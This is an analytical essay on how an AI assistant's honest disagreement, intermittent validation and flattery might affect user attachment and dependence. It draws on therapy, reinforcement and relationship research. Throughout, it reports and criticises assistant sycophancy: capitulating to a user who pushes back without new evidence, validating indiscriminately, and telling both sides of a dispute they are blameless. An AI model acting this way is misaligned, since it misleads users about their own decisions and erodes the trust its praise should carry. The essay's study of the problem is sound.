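Repair deals with a strain after it has appeared. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy, in which therapists constantly challenge clients while trying to make the challenge bearable. She designed it for people who repeatedly harmed themselves or attempted suicide, many of whom had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships and an intense fear of abandonment. These clients felt blamed when therapists pressed them to change, and often became angry or left. But if therapists offered only acceptance, the clients felt that nobody was taking their misery seriously enough to do something about it.

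Linehan's therapists therefore validate clients and push them to change, often at the same time. If a client cuts herself because her boyfriend didn't ring, the therapist might say that her panic makes sense, because so many people have left her, and that the cutting has to stop. They then go through the evening step by step to find the points where she could have acted differently. She also attends a class in skills such as tolerating distress, and can phone the therapist for help in using them. The therapist validates only what is valid, which here includes the panic but not the cutting. This is very close to the warmly challenging assistant's reply about the birthday dinner.

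A small 2002 trial by Linehan, Dimeff and colleagues, *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step*, tested what pressure to change adds to validation. It randomly assigned 23 women with both heroin dependence and borderline personality disorder to one of two year-long treatments. Eleven received dialectical behaviour therapy, which combines validation and acceptance with a push for change. The other twelve received the validation and acceptance without that push, plus a 12-step programme like that of Narcotics Anonymous. All the women also took a replacement opioid.

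| | Validation with pressure to change | Validation plus 12-step programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women who began | 11 | 12 |
| Stayed for the whole year | 64 percent | 100 percent |
| Opiate use in the last four months of treatment | Stayed down | Rose again |
| Urine tests positive for opiates four months after treatment | 27 percent | 33 percent |

No one left the validating treatment, while four of the eleven women in the challenging one did. This appears to support the view that challenge weakens attachment, but the result depends on very few people. If the two treatments retained people equally well, all four departures would come from the challenging one by chance about 4 percent of the time. If even one woman had also left the validating treatment, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. The four may also have left because of the extra work, and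 women in the other group may have stayed because of friends they made at the 12-step meetings.

The pressure seems to have helped, since the women who received it kept their drug use down throughout the treatment. They also reported it more accurately than the other group did. Perhaps clients hide less from a therapist who has already objected to something because they are less afraid of losing the therapist's approval. Linehan and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but it matches what clients are supposed to learn from repairing a conflict with their therapist.

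### A close bond and dependence

If repair or warm challenge does bring clients closer to their therapist, the result could be a healthy bond or an inability to manage without the therapist. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, set out to measure this inability and ended up distinguishing it from the bond. They emailed 2,949 outpatients of a large Dutch mental health institution and analysed the answers of 742. Many had a lot of experience with therapy, and a quarter had already had more than 173 sessions in their current treatment.

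The team wrote questions about being submissive, being emotionally needy and seeing no alternative to the treatment. They then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. The questions on emotional neediness split into two groups. One was about needing to stay in contact with the therapist. The other, which the team called "emotional bond", contained statements like "My therapist really understands me."

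The table gives the correlations. The alliance column shows a range because the researchers measured agreement on tasks, agreement on goals and the bond separately.

| Scale | Example | Alliance | "I am dependent on my treatment" | Severity of symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional bond | "My therapist cares about me" | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| Need for contact | "I dread ending the contact with my therapist" | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
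| Submissiveness | "I present all my decisions to my therapist" | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| No perceived alternatives | "Only my therapist can help me with my problems" | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Total dependence (without emotional bond) | | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Geurtzen and colleagues found that dependent patients had better alliances with their therapists, not worse ones as the researchers had expected. These patients also had more severe symptoms and less hope and confidence. Patients with a strong emotional bond had much better alliances than dependent patients did, along with milder symptoms and more hope.

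The team removed emotional bond from the final 18-question questionnaire because they judged that its statements described a normal, healthy relationship with a therapist, and because it was only weakly related to whether patients called themselves dependent. Their decision makes sense, but it was partly a choice about how to define dependence. When they analysed the scales together, emotional bond fell into the same group as the three they kept, and its correlation with total dependence was 0.53. Patients who feel close to their therapist therefore often feel dependent as well.

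The overlap between bond and dependence also hides how differently they relate to symptoms. The published correlations imply that, among patients with equally strong bonds, the correlation between dependence and symptoms would be about 0.38 instead of 0.21. This estimate is rough because only 376 patients had recent symptom scores. A study of AI assistants that combined bond and dependence in a single score could therefore easily find no relation to well-being, even if the two were related to it in opposite directions.

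Even the final questionnaire mixes attachment with dependence. Dreading the end of contact is separation distress, which is part of attachment. Believing that only one therapist can help is much closer to dependence, and this belief had the strongest link to symptoms. A single survey can't show which came first. Patients may get worse because they rely too much on a therapist, or they may rely on the therapist because they are very ill.

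The same group later followed 113 patients with personality disorders through nine months of group therapy. Some aspects of dependence rose and others fell, and patients whose dependence decreased also had a larger reduction in symptoms. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* reports that depressed patients who were more dependent at the start of a day programme may have improved less, and that dependence generally fell during treatment. Dependence changed during treatment in both studies, so it is probably not a fixed trait. It is still unclear whether reducing dependence helps people recover, because people who feel better also need their therapist less.

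The ICARE study also compared two very different treatments. In CBASP, therapists tell patients about their own positive and negative reactions to them, so that patients learn how they affect other people. The other treatment concentrates on how patients deal with their own thoughts. The study found no difference in dependence between the two, so there is little sign that frankness causes dependence. Frankness doesn't seem to prevent dependence either. For *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, Herzog, Häusler and colleagues (2021) asked 52 former CBASP inpatients about side effects. Ten agreed at least somewhat that something the therapist said had hurt them, and 45.2 percent reported dependence on the therapist. Those who did tended to respond less well to treatment. Herzog and colleagues point out that their patients were often isolated, lived on the ward for 12 weeks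 and may never have had such a warm relationship before. They also asked about dependence 6 to 12 months after discharge, when patients who hadn't recovered may have remembered the therapy less fondly.

### The dependency paradox

The psychologist Brooke Feeney's research on couples suggests that making an assistant less willing to comfort people could increase their dependence on it. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), she argued that people become more independent when their partner accepts their needs, which means responding sensitively to their distress instead of treating it as a nuisance. She used questionnaires, watched couples in a laboratory and followed them for six months. People whose partners accepted their needs tended to act and pursue their goals more independently.

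The explanation comes from the idea of a secure base. A man who knows that his wife will help if an interview goes badly can concentrate on the interview. If he isn't sure she will, he may call her repeatedly beforehand to check. Causation could also run the other way, since it's easier to accept someone's needs when they rarely have any. Feeney controlled the help people received in one laboratory task, but much of her evidence is correlational.

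An assistant seems well suited to giving people the reliable help that can make them less dependent, because it is available at any hour and never tires of a subject. A junior manager who needs its approval for every email might relax once she was certain of getting help, and start sending some without asking.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Helping takes a husband time and effort, so his wife tends to save her requests for the things she finds really hard and gets practice at everything else. She also has to cope while he is asleep or in a meeting. Asking an assistant takes almost no effort, and the manager has to do without it only when the site goes down, so being sure of help might make her ask more often. A partner who accepts that she is nervous about an email also doesn't usually write it for her, whereas an assistant will do so in seconds.

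The paradox is therefore more likely to hold for comfort than for doing the task. An assistant could tell the manager that it's natural to be nervous about writing to a director and ask what she wants to say. She would get the acceptance that Feeney studied and still write the email herself. Similarly, clients in dialectical behaviour therapy may phone between sessions for help using a skill, but a client who has harmed herself generally can't phone for the next 24 hours. The rule is meant to encourage clients to call before a crisis and to avoid rewarding self-harm with extra contact. A developer shouldn't copy that rule for someone in danger, who may have nobody else to turn to, but the purpose of the calls, to help clients act for themselves, is still useful.

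An experiment could settle much of this by giving one group of nervous writers an assistant that drafts for them and another group an assistant that reassures them and asks questions. After a month, the researchers would take both assistants away for a week and count the emails people sent. If the paradox holds, people who had received reassurance without drafts would cope better than people who had received neither.

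### Repair or capitulation

An assistant can already perform several steps of repair. It can acknowledge that it went too fast, validate the hurt, ask what the user heard, explain why it raised an objection, and offer to drop the subject for tonight. Noticing the rupture is harder, because a typed "you're probably right" gives no tone of voice or facial expression, and a user who withdraws can close the app, while a therapy client usually stays until the end of the hour. An assistant without memory also can't return to the disputed point next week, so leaving it for later means abandoning it.

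The therapist in Muran's example also said that he was hesitant to speak, and his patient saw that her anger had affected another person, who then stayed. An assistant can't honestly copy this, or at least not in a way that a user could verify. Seeing a relationship survive conflict only teaches her something valuable if it might not have survived. A user knows that her assistant won't sulk, cancel their next conversation or complain about her to others. She might still be relieved that it remains friendly after she has sworn at it, particularly if people have usually punished her for being angry. But because its forgiveness was never in doubt, the experience probably teaches her less about other people, and it may also strengthen her attachment to the assistant less.

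When a user objects, assistants most commonly apologize, and whether that counts as repair depends on what the assistant does with its original claim. Suppose the assistant has told the woman that her sister's lateness is weak evidence of contempt, and she answers that it obviously doesn't understand her family. It would be repairing the conflict if it apologized for brushing past how hurt she was, acknowledged that she knows her sister far better than it does, and said that it still sees other explanations for the lateness. If it instead agreed that her sister has clearly never respected her, it would be capitulating, because she gave it no new evidence. Had she added that her sister boasted in a text about making everyone wait, changing its mind would have been an ordinary correction rather than repair or capitulation.

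Therapists would recognise the assistant's giving in as itself a rupture. Muran counts deference and appeasement among the signs of withdrawal, and Babl and colleagues note that therapists can withdraw as well as clients. By giving in, the assistant has stopped working with the woman on her problem, even though the conversation now feels friendlier. She has also learned that disagreement ends when she complains, which is nearly the opposite of learning that a relationship can survive it. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often in conversations where users pushed back, which suggests that such disagreements often end this way.

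A study that only asked users how they felt would probably not distinguish an apology that keeps the assistant's objection from one that drops it, because both should bring a fallen rating back up. Researchers would have to read the transcripts and record whether the assistant kept its objection when the user had offered no new reason to drop it. They could then randomly assign people to an assistant that repairs the conflict without giving in, one that gives in, or one that never disagrees, and see which group was most attached a month later. The trial would need the group with no disagreements, a comparison that much of the research on therapists lacks.

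## Intermittent validation

An assistant that approves when a user has done well and objects when she hasn't will validate her only some of the time. Slot machines also pay out only some of the time, and people play them for hours. If intermittent validation has the same effect, developers who train an assistant to flatter less could make it harder to stop using.

Research on chatbot addiction leaves open whether intermittent validation increases attachment. *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025) lists four design features that may encourage addiction: replies that vary unpredictably, the instant display of replies, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. Training against sycophancy would make replies less agreeable but might also make approval less predictable. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes other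 features that can draw users in, such as endless topics of conversation and chatbots that seem invested in the relationship. Neither requires approval to be rare or random.

### Schedules of reward

The comparison with slot machines draws on experiments in which animals worked for rewards. Psychologists call a reward "reinforcement" when it makes the behaviour it follows more likely, and they call the rule for when it comes a "schedule". *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces the standard classification of schedules to a 1957 book by Ferster and Skinner. A schedule can be fixed or variable, and it can depend on the number of responses (ratio) or on the time that has passed (interval).

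| Schedule | An assistant on this schedule would praise |
|---|---|
| Continuous | every message |
| Fixed ratio | every third message |
| Variable ratio | one message in three on average, at random |
| Fixed interval | the first message after each hour |
| Variable interval | the first message after a gap that keeps changing |

Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning after an unpredictable number of plays. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, such schedules produce high, steady rates of responding that are hard to stop, whereas behaviour rewarded every time dies out quickly once the rewards end.

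Experimenters test the effect of intermittent rewards in two phases, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* calls acquisition and extinction. Subjects earn rewards for a response during acquisition, and the rewards stop or shrink during extinction. Subjects who were rewarded only some of the time usually keep responding for longer than those rewarded every time, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions* reports that the effect occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions, but *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested it mainly in animals.

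Persistence is not the same as strength of attachment. Someone who loses a coin in a vending machine might try only once more, while a gambler can keep playing a slot machine after twenty straight losses because he doesn't suspect a fault. That doesn't mean he is fonder of the machine. Similarly, a user who mourned GPT-4o and cancelled her subscription the same day would show strong attachment but almost no persistence.

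The effect also applies only to existing habits. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* points out that partial reward slows initial learning. Unlike a caged rat, a new user who gets little approval can switch to a rival product before any habit forms.

### A worked example

A simple model of learning makes it easier to see what needs explaining. Let V be how strongly a user expects validation when she sends a message, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each message, r is 1 if the assistant validated her and 0 if it didn't, and her expectation changes by the rule

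V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old V. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much each experience changes her expectation. With α = 0.2, her expectation moves a fifth of the way toward what happened. If she starts at 0 and the assistant validates every message, V rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and eventually approaches 1. If the assistant validates half her messages at random, V fluctuates around 0.5.

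Then the assistant stops validating her, so r is 0 and each message multiplies V by 0.8. Suppose she gives up once V falls below 0.1. Starting from 1, this takes 11 messages (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09), and starting from 0.5 it takes 8 (0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.08). The model therefore predicts that the user with constant validation will keep going longer, the opposite of what usually happens in the experiments. Choosing a different cut-off below 0.5 wouldn't change this, because V always takes about three messages to fall from 1 to 0.5.

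The model leaves out whether the user can tell that something has changed. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes an explanation in which partial reward makes extinction harder to distinguish from what came before. A single refusal is a surprise if the assistant has always validated her, but two or three in a row are normal if it has validated half her messages at random. Five in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so she then has reason to think the assistant has changed.

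The table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming she becomes suspicious when a run of refusals has less than a 5 percent chance of happening by luck.

| Messages validated before the change | Refusals in a row before she suspects a change | Chance of that run by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 2 | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 | 3 percent |
| 20 percent | 14 | 4 percent |

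*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* develops this idea into a fuller model, in which a learner keeps revising its beliefs about which hidden situation it is in. Other researchers explain the effect by the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. After fourteen refusals, a user who used to be validated one time in five has missed fewer than three expected validations. On either explanation, she keeps writing because she has had little evidence that anything has changed, not because of her feelings about the assistant.

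Two older theories put more weight on frustration and memory. In frustration theory, a subject that often goes unrewarded learns to keep responding while frustrated. In sequential theory, it learns that a run of failures tends to end in a reward. An assistant that objects and then gives in when the user argues would teach her the same thing. After a month of winning arguments this way, she might push back six or seven times against an assistant that had stopped conceding. An assistant that gives in is therefore more like a slot machine than one that maintains a reasonable objection, because it rewards the user's persistence at unpredictable moments.

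### Kindness between attacks

Research on abusive relationships comes closer to measuring attachment, because it studies people who remain deeply attached to partners who hurt them. In 1981, Donald Dutton and Susan Painter named this traumatic bonding. They theorized that it develops when one partner has much more power than the other and the abuse alternates with good treatment.

Henderson (1994), in *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not*, explains how unequal power and intermittent abuse are supposed to bond a woman to her partner. The woman with less power comes to think less of herself and feels less able to manage without him. After an attack, he may apologise, promise to change and say he loves her. This relieves the fear he caused, and for a time he resembles the husband she hoped for. If she leaves, her fear subsides, she dwells more on the good times, and the bond pulls her back.

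Henderson also reviews animal experiments, including one from 1955 in which dogs that people sometimes indulged and sometimes punished became more strongly oriented towards humans than dogs that people always indulged. Testing whether intermittent validation strengthens attachment requires this kind of comparison between mixed and constant kindness, but the experiment was on dogs, and the mixed treatment included punishment.

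Dutton and Painter (1993) tested the theory in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* by interviewing 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Fifty of the relationships had been physically violent. They measured abuse, its intermittency and the balance of power, along with the women's attachment, self-esteem and trauma symptoms, and assessed the women again six months later. The attachment questionnaire included statements such as "Without him I have nothing to live for", which suggests desperation as much as fondness.

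The women's attachment had fallen by about 27 percent after six months. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55 percent of the variation in how attached they still were. Intermittency and shifts in power were the strongest predictors.

The slot machine argument depends on unpredictable reward, and these results provide no evidence that unpredictable reward strengthens a bond, because the study's "intermittency" score didn't measure predictability. For the first, worst and last incidents of abuse, each woman rated her partner's behaviour before, during and after on a scale from −5 to +5. Her score came from the size of the swing between "during" and "after". A man who went from −5 in an attack to +4 the next morning would produce a swing of 9, whether he attacked every Saturday or at random.

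The study also had no group with consistently kind partners. It can suggest that women felt more attached after extreme swings than after milder ones, but not that they felt more attached than they would have to someone who always treated them well. Attachment may also have biased the women's memories. According to the theory, women who are still attached concentrate on the good times, so they might rate an apology more generously and get a higher intermittency score as a result.

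Henderson analysed 63 women from the same project and found no consistent link between abuse and emotional involvement with the former partner. Women whose abuse was more intermittent were slightly more likely to expect a reconciliation, but the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant. A preoccupied attachment pattern, in which people think poorly of themselves and idealise others, was a better predictor. After Henderson adjusted for the abuse, more preoccupied women were more likely to say they still loved the man and wanted him back (0.42). If that pattern existed before the relationship, some of the apparent effect of the partner's behaviour may come from differences between the women. But abuse can also damage how a woman sees herself, and Henderson assessed the pattern only after the women had left.

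Reid, Haskell and colleagues (2013), in *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding*, found no widely accepted theory of how trauma bonds form. They list four features that crimes such as kidnapping and partner violence share: the victim fears for her survival, sees some kindness in the abuser, is isolated and can't escape. Few of these features are present in conversations with an honest assistant.

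| Condition | Does an honest assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Marked imbalance of power | Rarely, since the user can ignore its advice, though a dependent user may feel powerless |
| Abuse or other mistreatment | No, unless its disagreement turns into hostile attack |
| Kindness in between | Yes, if it is warm |
| Fear for one's survival | No |
| Isolation from other people | Not by design, though some users are already isolated |
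| No means of escape | No, since the user can close the app |

An assistant that disagrees honestly clearly meets only one of the conditions, warmth, and warmth can create a bond without any abuse. Isolation is, if anything, a greater concern with flattery, which left people in the three-week trial less satisfied with their real-world interactions. An assistant that belittled a lonely user for days and then comforted her would meet more of the conditions, but that isn't honest disagreement.

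### Attraction to someone who may not like you

Uncertainty might strengthen a bond even without mistreatment. People generally like those who like them, which psychologists call the reciprocity principle. Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert (2010), in *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not*, suspected an exception when we are unsure whether someone likes us. Once we know that somebody likes us, they reasoned, we work out why and stop thinking about it. If we aren't sure, we keep thinking about the person and may take that as a sign of our own interest.

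The researchers told 47 female students at the University of Virginia that male students elsewhere had rated their Facebook profiles. Each woman then looked at the profiles of four attractive, fictitious men. Some women were told that these four had liked them more than any of the other raters had, and others that the four had given them average ratings. The rest were told that it could be either. The women then rated how attracted they were to the men and how often the men had come to mind.

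| What the women heard | Attraction (standardised) | Thoughts about the men (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked you best or about average | 0.57 | 5.07 |
| Liked you best | 0.12 | 3.56 |
| Liked you about average | −0.62 | 4.63 |

Women who didn't know how much the men liked them were more attracted to the men than women who knew the men liked them best (p = 0.04). The effect size calculated from the published averages and spreads is large (d is about 0.85), but with roughly 16 women in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. There is weaker support for the proposed explanation that uncertainty increased attraction by making women think about the men more. Women who believed the men had liked them only an average amount thought about them nearly as often as the uncertain women did, but were the least attracted. Whitchurch and colleagues also tested whether extra thinking accounted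 for the extra attraction, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

No one seems to have published a direct replication attempt, so the finding still rests mainly on this small experiment. *When Honesty Isn't the Best Policy*, Whitchurch's dissertation, reports three studies of the same idea, but they come from the same laboratory. The 2010 experiment also ended before any of the women could meet a man, and the authors doubted whether uncertainty would still help once a relationship had begun.

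Another reason the experiment is a poor model of honest disagreement is that its effect depended on the uncertain women not knowing what the men thought of them. A user may wonder beforehand what an assistant will say, but once it tells her she was right to apologise and wrong to shout, she no longer has to guess. A vague reply such as "that's certainly one way to handle it" would keep her guessing for longer. The women also had little to fear, since the worse possibility was only that the men had found them average. A user who may hear that she hurt her father has more reason to dread the answer than to daydream about it.

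### Approval that a user can earn

An honest assistant's validation depends on what the user does or plans to do. If she rings her sister to apologise, she can expect approval, and if she plans to uninvite her sister from Christmas by text, she can expect an objection. When validation is arbitrary, the user can't predict or earn it.

Two assistants can give the same amount of validation but differ in whether it depends on the quality of the user's decisions. Suppose half of a user's decisions are good. A contingent assistant that validates 90 percent of her good decisions and 10 percent of her poor ones gives as much validation as an arbitrary one that validates half of all her decisions at random.

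| | Contingent | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions validated | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Poor decisions validated | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Total, if half her decisions are good | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Total, if she improves and 80 percent are good | 74 percent | 50 percent |
| Replies she can predict correctly | 90 percent | 50 percent |

At first, these assistants would validate her equally often, although only one of them rewards her for deciding well. An experiment could match the amount of validation in this way and compare how attached people become.

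The discrimination account predicts that, at the same overall rate of validation, approval a user can earn should produce less of the persistence seen in slot machine players than arbitrary approval does. Suppose both assistants stop validating altogether. A user of the arbitrary one needs about five refusals before she suspects anything. A user of the contingent one, if she can recognise her own good decisions, needs only two that go without approval, because that would happen just 1 percent of the time (0.1²) if the assistant were still validating as before.

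The assistants also reinforce different behaviour. A slot machine's payouts depend on whether someone plays, but not on how well. The arbitrary assistant likewise rewards the user for sending messages, while the contingent one rewards her for handling her sister better, which she mostly does away from the screen. This could help the contingent assistant serve as a secure base. But she only gets its approval if she reports back, so she might fall into the habit of telling it about everything she does well. The approval may also mean more to her because she knows the assistant could have withheld it.

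Arbitrary treatment can preoccupy people in a way that earned approval may not. The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims* quotes a survivor, "Luna", whose loving partner would suddenly change: "I spent hours thinking if I did something to make him switch." She was looking for a rule that would help her win back his affection. Her case is far more serious than a disagreement with a chatbot, and all the women in the study reported childhood trauma. But a user might search in a milder way, rereading her messages to find out why the assistant sounded delighted yesterday and cool today.

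### When honest feedback feels arbitrary

A user can only earn approval if she can work out what it depends on, and an honest developer could make that difficult by accident. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an assistant might call the same email to her sister fair on Monday and passive-aggressive on Tuesday. A new version of the model might apply a stricter standard without announcement. The standard might also be too vague to use. If the assistant tells her that one apology sounds "authentic" and another doesn't, she learns little about how to write the next one.

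Even well-founded feedback can seem random, especially to beginners. A novice writer may get praise for one paragraph and criticism for the next without seeing any difference between them. Giving reasons would help. If the assistant says "This apology works because you don't bring up her lateness again," the user knows what earned the approval. But the assistant has to apply the same reason next week, because changing it each time would only make inconsistent feedback seem carefully considered.

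Instructing a model to validate less doesn't ensure that the remaining validation is deserved. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation between young adults and a GPT-4o agent that helped them think about their careers over four days. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the agent's instructions were not to be "overly agreeable" or validate everything automatically, and to ask gently challenging questions. The agent validated people in 51.7 percent of its turns and challenged them in 1.2 percent. Over half of the participants never received a challenge.

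The validation hardly depended on what the person had just done. It followed 48 to 57 percent of the time when they explored options, described a difficulty, changed a plan or typed a few words, and 67 percent of the time when they committed to something. This pattern is close to that of the coin-flipping assistant.

The comparison has limits. Nepal and colleagues counted brief openers such as "Great", and without these the agent validated people in about a third of its turns. They also sorted messages by type rather than quality, since nobody could judge whether a stranger had chosen the right career. They therefore couldn't detect whether some of the praise followed good ideas more often than bad ones, as it may have.

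Firmer instructions may still have reduced how often the agent validated students. An earlier version, with only a mild warning against too much positive feedback, did so in 84 percent of its turns. But the participants also changed between versions, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop. If they do, the developers made validation rarer but left it nearly as indiscriminate, which is a plausible result of any crude attempt to reduce flattery.

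The share of turns with validation ranged from 24 to 73 percent across participants, but it didn't predict how they felt in the evening or how engaging or enjoyable they found the activities. People who received more praise reported more doubt about their careers, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for their initial doubt. Participants may not have noticed any pattern in the validation. One wrote that the study had "just reaffirmed things I already knew". Random praise from a friendly agent may be too trivial to affect people the way a jackpot does, at least over four days and on a subject like career plans. Nepal and colleagues didn't measure attachment, so we don't know whether anyone was sorry to lose the agent.

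No chatbot study seems to have randomly assigned people to different schedules of validation. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues and the three-week trial both kept each participant's assistant the same throughout. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a preregistered experiment from 2025, participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent it a farewell and rated how its reply made them feel. They rated their enjoyment separately from their curiosity about what the chatbot would say next, which roughly matches the difference between liking and wanting. The same questions would suit a study of validation schedules, because unpredictable approval could make people more curious about the next reply without making them fonder of the assistant.

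## Why approval from a critic can count for more

Occasional praise may also matter for the simpler reason that it is informative. People show an assistant a job application because they want to know whether it's good, and "this is excellent" doesn't help them if the assistant says that about everything. Informative approval gives users a good reason to trust and rely on the assistant, but that doesn't necessarily make them attached to it.

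### What a compliment is worth

Suppose a user has drafted an application letter and thinks it is as likely to be good as bad. One assistant is a flatterer that praises 98 percent of good drafts and 90 percent of bad ones. Another is an honest critic that praises 85 percent of good drafts and 20 percent of bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a draft is good once an assistant has praised it:

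P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) × P(good) / P(praise)

P(praise | good) is the chance of praise if the draft is good. P(praise) is the chance of praise for any draft, which is 94 percent for the flatterer and 52.5 percent for the critic. Praise from the flatterer raises the user's belief that the draft is good from 50 percent to 52 percent (0.98 × 0.5 / 0.94). Praise from the critic raises it to 81 percent (0.85 × 0.5 / 0.525). The table shows the same calculation for 100 good drafts and 100 bad ones.

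| | Flatterer | Honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts praised | 98 | 85 |
| Bad drafts praised | 90 | 20 |
| Chance that a praised draft is good | 52 percent | 81 percent |
| Chance that a criticised draft is good | 17 percent | 16 percent |

As the last row shows, the flatterer's criticism is almost as informative as the critic's, because a draft has to be fairly bad before the flatterer objects. But the flatterer criticises only 12 of the 200 drafts, so the user rarely benefits from this.

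Being hard to please doesn't make an assistant's praise informative either. If it praised 10 percent of good drafts and 9 percent of bad ones, its praise would raise her belief that a draft was good only to 53 percent. On the learning account of occasional reward, such an assistant might still keep her coming back. On this account, its praise is of no use to her because it hardly depends on the quality of her work.

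Real assistants differ in this respect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth had no such instructions. Each version responded to 1,591 personal disputes, each told once from each side. The strongly flattering version told both parties that they were not to blame in 63 percent of the disputes, compared with 25 percent for the version with no such instructions and 19 percent for the one that put accuracy first. If the woman and her sister had each described the birthday dinner to the strongly flattering version, it might well have told both that they were not to blame.

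### Finding out who is honest

The user can draw these conclusions only if she knows how often each assistant praises bad drafts. If she mistakes the flatterer for an honest critic, its praise will raise her belief to 81 percent instead of the correct 52 percent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a similar Bayesian argument to explain how feedback that merely confirms a guess can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

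In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn which assistants to believe. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. For the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each discussion quickly learned which AI to believe. The AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the one that had always been wrong. Participants who never saw the correct answers did not learn this. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that had always been right only 38 percent.

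Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw it make mistakes. A good record seems to have protected trust that the AI already had, so "earned trust" is a slightly misleading phrase. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuading people, which suggests that a critic is at a disadvantage when competing with a flatterer.

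An honest assistant should therefore gain most where users soon find out whether it was right. A programmer can find out by running the code. A job applicant has to wait weeks for a reply, and even an excellent letter may be rejected because someone else had more experience. The woman who quarrelled with her sister may never find out why her sister was late, so she is unlikely to discover that the assistant that doubted her was the better judge.

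### An evaluator who comes round

People might also become fond of a critic who changes his mind about them. Finkel and Baumeister, in *Attraction and Rejection*, credit Aronson and Linder (1965) with testing whether we are more attracted to people who grow to like us than to people who liked us from the beginning. In the experiment, 80 female students each had seven short meetings with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. After each meeting, the participant overheard what the other student thought of her. She then rated how much she liked this student.

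| What she overheard | Liking (−10 to +10) |
|---|---|
| Negative remarks that became positive | 7.67 |
| Positive remarks throughout | 6.42 |
| Negative remarks throughout | 2.52 |
| Positive remarks that became negative | 0.87 |

Participants rated the convert 1.25 points higher than the constant admirer, a statistically significant difference. *Top 5 Classic Studies in the Psychology of Attraction* gives the usual explanation, that winning someone over is more rewarding than being liked all along. Aronson and Linder also suggested that someone who starts out critical may seem more discerning, which is close to the Bayesian argument.

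Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. One experiment compared the first two sequences in the table and also varied the evaluator's credibility, which should matter if people like a convert because her praise is more believable. The researchers didn't find the basic effect at all. The original finding is therefore weak support for any claim about assistants. It also concerned liking after a single session, which is very different from attachment.

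It's also unclear which users would see an assistant's remarks turn from negative to positive. An honest assistant judges each draft on its merits, so this would happen only if the user's work improved. The user might then be fond of the assistant, or just pleased with her own progress.

If a developer made a flattering assistant more critical, its existing users would experience the opposite sequence, approval followed by criticism. According to the *gain-loss theory of interpersonal attraction*, we like a person who changes in this way even less than someone who was negative throughout, though in the 1965 experiment that difference could have been due to chance. If the theory is right, some of the anger at GPT-5 came from losing approval that users were used to, and people who had never used the older model would have minded GPT-5 less.

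### Users who agree with their critics

The psychologist William Swann proposed that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because it makes the world more predictable. He called this self-verification, and argued that it applies even to people who think badly of themselves. In experiments by Swann and his colleagues, such people tended to choose to meet someone who had evaluated them unfavourably over one who had evaluated them favourably. A study of married couples, *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"* (Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde, 1992), is more relevant to attachment. People with a poor opinion of themselves were more committed to their spouse if the spouse shared that opinion than if the spouse thought highly of them.

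In another of Swann's experiments, people with negative views of themselves judged unfavourable feedback to be more accurate, but it still made them feel worse. Here too, then, people may want something they don't like. Someone might keep going back to a critic because he seems right about her, even though she feels miserable each time.

Earlier research had produced mixed results. *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* describes work in which people preferred evaluators who agreed with their own view of how well they could do a particular task. But when the evaluation was about lasting personality traits, people with low self-esteem were more attracted to evaluators who praised them.

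The effect of an assistant's approval depends largely on what the user thinks badly of. Suppose she gives her letter only a 10 percent chance of being good. Praise from a flatterer would raise that to 11 percent, while praise from an honest critic would raise it to 32 percent. A user with low self-esteem has especially good reason to value an honest assistant, because flattery can hardly change her mind about her work.

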